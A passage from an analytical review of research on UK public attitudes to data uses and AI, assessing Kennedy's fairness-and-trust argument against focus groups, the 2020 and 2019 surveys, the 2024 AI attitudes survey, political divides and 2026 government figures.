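Kennedy had already come across the concern for fairness in earlier research on social media companies. For *On fairness*, Kennedy, Elgesem and Miguel (2017) held focus groups in the UK, Norway and Spain about social media data mining, the large-scale analysis of what users post and do. Participants' views of particular practices varied, but a concern for fairness commonly informed them. The researchers connected this concern to *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should move only in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. By that standard, for example, a photo meant for friends should not be passed to an insurer.

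The 2017 study also linked fairness to social justice, so the connection with equity was not entirely new. The later interviews seem to put more weight on who gets left out, perhaps because the examples were different. Benefit claimants have no other department to go to, whereas people who dislike how a social network treats them can leave it.

Kennedy's broader argument also requires people who think a data use is unfair to distrust the organisation behind it. Kerry's remarks support part of this link. She had struggled with a government system, imagined a poorer person struggling with it, and hated the thought of vulnerable people having to use it. To distrust the DWP, she would also have to conclude that it was careless or indifferent towards such people and would treat their data the same way. That conclusion is an inference, because in the remarks that Ditchfield and colleagues quote,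 Kerry talks about her anger but not about trust.

Even calling this a judgement of unfairness requires some interpretation. In the quoted remarks, participants call the identity checks "exclusive", "really bad" and "horrendous", but nobody uses the word "unfair". A person could also think the checks unfair and still trust the DWP to keep data safe, much as Brian in the BBC groups trusted the broadcaster's intentions but not its security.

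In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Kennedy told MPs that how people already feel about an organisation affects how they feel about its data practices. According to the University of Sheffield, the project's survey later found that some trust issues come from attitudes to organisations or sectors in general. Someone who already resents the DWP, for example, may be quicker to see its identity check as unfair.

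These studies show that people raise fairness when they explain how they feel about data uses, but they don't show that people's trust depends on it. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) covers ten focus groups and ten interviews about a planned government data library, in which participants saw transparency as paramount for building trust. If mentioning something alongside trust were enough to show that trust depends on it, the evidence for transparency would be as good as the evidence for fairness.

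An experiment could test the link more directly. Researchers could describe the same DWP check to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one that anyone who fails can quickly prove their identity in person, and then ask both how fair the check seemed and how far they trusted the DWP with data. If the in-person option made the check seem fairer but did not change trust, that would be some evidence against Kennedy's account.

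## Surveys of awareness, attitudes and differences between groups

Taylor and colleagues surveyed 2,000 UK adults online in September and October 2020 to find out whether people who know more about data uses generally feel better about them, which interviews and focus groups cannot show. They recruited people to match the population on gender, age, income and disability, then added people from groups that would otherwise have been too small to analyse, including Black and Asian people, LGBTQ+ people and Universal Credit claimants.

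Respondents marked 19 statements about data as true or false, or said they didn't know. 91% knew that organisations track what people do online, but 56% wrongly thought that a website with a privacy policy won't share their data without permission. One statement counted as false was that organisations track people's eye movements to see what they look at online. The researchers had taken it from an earlier survey, and some of them suspected it was true.

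Respondents then gave their opinions on ten more statements. Most wanted to know who has access to data about them (83%), wanted more control over how organisations use it (83%) and opposed companies profiting from personal data (60%). Even so, 52% agreed that collecting and analysing data can be good for society.

### Awareness and criticism

Taylor and colleagues used *latent class analysis*, which assumes that a sample contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimates those patterns and who probably belongs to each group. A simple count of correct answers would have been misleading, because 13 of the 19 statements were true. Someone who marked everything true would get 13 right, and so would someone who recognised all the true statements and said they didn't know about the rest.

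Researchers have to choose how many groups to look for. Taylor and colleagues tried every number from two to ten, and none was clearly best statistically. They settled on four groups for awareness and four for attitudes because these were easy to interpret and large enough to compare.

On awareness, the "Aware" mostly answered correctly, "Believers" tended to think everything was true, "Disbelievers" tended to think everything was false, and "Don't knows" were mostly unsure. On attitudes, the "Critical" strongly opposed practices such as companies profiting from personal data and strongly wanted more control. The "Cautious" held similar opinions less strongly. The "Neutral" mostly neither agreed nor disagreed, and the "Agree" class agreed with nearly everything.

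| Awareness class (share of sample) | Critical | Cautious | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware (25%) | 46% | 31% | 9% | 14% |
| Believers (38%) | 37% | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Disbelievers (14%) | 20% | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Don't knows (23%) | 34% | 41% | 19% | 7% |
| Everyone | 36% | 34% | 13% | 17% |

(The Cautious figures for the Aware and the Disbelievers are what remains after subtracting the other three.)

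The Aware made up a quarter of the sample, or about 500 people. About 230 of them were in the Critical class, compared with about 180 expected if they had been as critical as respondents in general.

The Aware and the Believers both thought that organisations do a great deal with people's data, but the Aware were better at telling what really happens from what doesn't, and more of them were Critical. Imagining more surveillance therefore doesn't fully explain why people dislike it more. The result is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts, because that model blames distrust on a lack of knowledge.

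The result is still a correlation, and people who already distrust technology companies may become more aware because they read more about them. Education and gender probably don't explain it. Graduates were more likely to be Aware but hardly more likely to be Critical, while women were less likely to be Aware and more likely to be Critical. Age may explain part of the low figure for Disbelievers, many of whom were young.

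Careless answering could also produce a pattern like this. A respondent who ticks the same column throughout cannot be in the Aware or Critical class, because both require varied answers. The researchers removed people who typed nonsense or finished suspiciously fast, but some careless respondents probably remained. A rough check is to leave out the Neutral and Agree classes, where people who ticked a single column would be. Among those who remain, about 60% of the Aware were Critical, against about 51% of respondents as a whole, so carelessness is unlikely to be the full explanation.

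The researchers told everyone the correct answers before asking for their opinions. The awareness classes therefore reflect what people knew beforehand, while the attitudes reflect what they thought after learning the answers. The classes still differed in their attitudes, which suggests that brief information would not be enough to bring their views together. But because the researchers did not measure attitudes beforehand, they cannot tell whether the answers reassured some people and alarmed others. They could have measured the effect of information directly by giving the answers to a random half of the sample.

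The Aware were the most critical, even though they generally recognised the helpful data uses too. This counts against defending the deficit model by arguing that the public mainly lacks knowledge of the benefits, although respondents were less sure about some of them, such as protecting people from scams. A better defence is that the statements mostly tested whether people knew that certain things happen. They did not test whether people understood, for example, how a hospital protects its records, and this kind of knowledge might be more reassuring.

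People can also be Critical without being distrustful. A patient may strongly want to know who can see her records and still trust her GP with them. The survey therefore provides evidence against the idea that awareness makes people more content with data uses, but less evidence about trust.

Taylor and colleagues see the result as a reason to change how data is used. They still encourage transparency and data literacy projects, despite citing objections from *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (2023), which Kennedy co-wrote with Jo Bates and others.

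### Small differences between groups

The survey gave less support to Kennedy's claim that social position shapes how people see data uses. Attitudes differed clearly by age, but not much by any other factor the researchers analysed.

| Group | Critical | Cautious | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 27% | 33% | 18% | 22% |
| Aged 55–64 | 44% | 34% | 15% | 8% |
| Aged 65 or over | 42% | 38% | 10% | 11% |
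| Men | 33% | 35% | 15% | 18% |
| Women | 39% | 34% | 11% | 16% |
| White British | 35% | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Asian | 35% | 33% | 12% | 20% |
| Black | 38% | 20% | 11% | 31% |
| Disabled | 37% | 30% | 13% | 19% |
| Not disabled | 36% | 36% | 13% | 16% |

The article's text contradicts its tables in two places. In their discussion, the researchers write that older people were more likely to be Disbelievers, but 26% of people aged 18 to 24 were Disbelievers, compared with 9% of those aged 55 or over. They also write that Black respondents were more likely to be Neutral, but only 11% were, slightly fewer than in the whole sample. Black respondents were instead more likely to be in the Agree class, at 31% against 17% overall.

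That figure is hard to interpret because it comes from only about 120 people, and because members of the Agree class tended to agree with statements that don't fit together, such as that they had no strong opinions about data collection and that they were concerned about the role of companies in public services. Some may have reluctantly accepted data uses while wanting more control over them, and others may have answered without much thought. The figure doesn't show that Black respondents were happier with data uses, especially as slightly more of them than average were in the Critical class.

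The article's biggest omission is income. The researchers made a particular effort to recruit Universal Credit claimants, but the article compares groups only by gender, ethnicity, education, age, disability and sexuality. It therefore can't show whether poverty affects attitudes, though poverty is central to Kennedy's argument.

Taylor and colleagues also report that people outside disadvantaged groups worried about how data uses might harm those groups, though they give no figure for this. They take this as evidence that inequality matters to people's views even when they are not its victims. This fits the interviews, in which comfortable professionals worried about poor claimants. But it differs from Kennedy's initial claim, because if a well-paid consultant and a benefit claimant are equally worried about claimants, they both care about inequality, but their own positions have not made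 their views differ.

### Preferences for control

An earlier survey tested for differences by income. In May 2019, Hartman and colleagues asked 2,169 UK adults about eight ways of managing personal data. Respondents rated some of them from 0 to 10 and chose between randomly selected pairs. The personal data store had the highest average rating (7.7), just ahead of a public regulator with the power to fine organisations (7.6) and a card that would opt people out of data collection (7.5). A data cooperative scored 5.9. The existing arrangement, in which people accept a company's terms, had the lowest rating (4.9).

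The researchers also ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between packages of features. For example, they might choose between medical data that they control themselves and use for their own insights, and financial data that a city council looks after and an organisation uses to benefit the public. A computer combines the features at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Giving control to the individual rather than a company made people about 30 percentage points more likely to choose a package. Using the data to benefit society rather than for profit added about 15 points, and the type of data had much less effect.

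The apparently strong support in the survey shows that people like the idea of individual control, but the earlier discussions give a better sense of what might go wrong in practice. People in those discussions doubted that a store would be secure or that they would have time to manage it. The survey twice described the store as secure and did not mention the work involved, so respondents were rating a store that had already overcome one of the main objections. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against leaving citizens to make all the decisions.

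The regulator's high rating deserves as much attention as the data store's, because a regulator requires much less of individuals and 96% of respondents wanted companies held accountable for misusing their data. The two are also compatible, since a regulator could police the companies that people allow to access their data stores.

More knowledgeable respondents rated the existing arrangement about half a point lower than less knowledgeable ones did, a small difference in the same direction as the 2020 result. Younger people rated it about a point higher than people aged 35 or over. Household income, ethnicity, gender and education made no clear difference. However, 99% of respondents used the internet every day, so the survey largely missed people with little access to it.

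### Attitudes to AI

A later survey deliberately included more people with low incomes or few digital skills, and more Black and Asian people, and it found clearer differences between groups. It was part of Public Voices in AI, a year-long project in 2024 and 2025 to bring public views into AI research and policy. Kennedy was on the project team. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 people from a randomly recruited panel, 222 of them by telephone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports the results.

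The researchers asked people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI, then subtracted concern from benefit to get a net benefit score between -3 and 3. Detecting cancer risk from scans averaged 1.34 and police facial recognition 1.17, but mental health chatbots averaged -0.56.

Differences between ethnic groups depended heavily on what AI was used for. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public. Yet 80% of both groups thought that large language models such as ChatGPT were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. Black and Asian people's greater concern about police facial recognition therefore did not amount to distrust of AI in general.

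People on low incomes had lower net benefit scores for most uses, even when the researchers allowed for differences in age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. This supports Kennedy's claim about social position better than either of the earlier surveys did. But poorer people aren't always more worried. 42% of them were concerned about large language models, compared with 47% of the public, but they were also less likely to see benefits. People with few digital skills showed the same pattern more strongly. They may expect less from technology they find hard to use.

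The survey fits less well with Kennedy's case against the deficit model. For six of the eight uses, people who had heard of the use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. The exceptions were police facial recognition and large language models.

Differences in the questions may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2020 survey. Only 18% of people had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims, but having heard of it requires much less knowledge than sorting true statements about data from false ones. People who have heard of an obscure technology may also be enthusiasts, although the researchers tried to allow for this by including people's general views of technology in their analysis.

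Awareness went with more favourable views of driverless cars and welfare assessments, which the public on balance viewed negatively, but not of facial recognition, one of the most popular uses. Kennedy could also reply that awareness should affect views of each use differently because some uses deserve more trust than others, but this doesn't fit the pattern very well. Awareness doesn't always go with criticism, and neither survey shows what would happen if people learned more.

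### Politics and fairness

Political views may explain some of what looks like an effect of social position. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, compared the most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of respondents to the same 2024 survey. On average, the left gave AI that assesses welfare claims a net benefit score of -0.6, and the right gave it 0.2. People with libertarian and authoritarian views differed by a similar amount, and both divides were also large for police facial recognition.

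When Sippy and colleagues allowed for political views as well as age, ethnicity, education and digital skills, people on higher incomes still scored all eight uses more favourably, by 0.15 to 0.35 points. Black and Asian respondents also remained more negative about police facial recognition. These differences are modest on a scale from -3 to 3. Together, politics and all the personal characteristics explained between 1% and 16% of the variation in scores, depending on the use, so they are a poor guide to what an individual thinks of a particular system.

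When asked about AI in welfare assessments, 23% of the left-wing group worried about discrimination, compared with 8% of the right-wing group. Perhaps people do judge systems by whether they seem fair, as Kennedy claims, but disagree about what fairness requires or how likely unfairness is. If so, a department that made its system seem fairer to one group might not satisfy the other. The groups agreed more on regulation, with 76% of the left and 70% of the right saying that laws on AI would make them more comfortable with it.

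### Who asks the questions

Public Voices in AI also reviewed some 320 pieces of evidence on what people think of AI. Oman writes in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is positive, while critics tend to find concern. Both may be accurately reporting what people told them if, for example, enthusiasts study cancer detection and critics study policing. But Oman and Cannizzaro, in *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, list ways in which reports play down concern, such as leading with the positive findings.

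Oman also criticises what she calls "inclusion washing", when researchers target a particular group to give the impression that the group accepts a technology. Her example is a study that found Black women support AI in breast cancer diagnosis, but which surveyed only Black women and used questions whose wording made support easy to find. Other researchers include diverse groups but never analyse how the groups' answers differ.

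Some of this applies to Kennedy's own work. She and her colleagues are critics of current data uses, so by the review's reasoning we should expect them to find concern. They recruited extra benefit claimants for their 2020 survey, but in the published article they did not compare these claimants with other people. The 2024 survey is more convincing in these respects because it included questions about the benefits of data uses as well as concerns, and its analysis covered the groups that had been specially recruited.

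### Attitudes in 2026

People in Britain have since become warier of AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics surveyed 3,510 adults in June 2026 and found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024. The age pattern differed slightly from the one in Kennedy's surveys. Adults under 50 were much more likely than older people to expect AI to benefit them personally, but no less likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits.

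Public concern about AI rose even as the technology became more familiar. In the 2024 survey, 40% of people had used a large language model for at least one of the listed tasks. The government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, and news coverage may have made people warier.

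DSIT also asked how comfortable people were with different organisations using data. For finding patterns and trends, 75% were comfortable with the public sector using data and 54% with businesses. For making better decisions and delivering services, the figures were 79% and 77%. The word "better" may have raised the second pair of figures, but people's doubts about businesses seem to depend a good deal on what the businesses want the data for.
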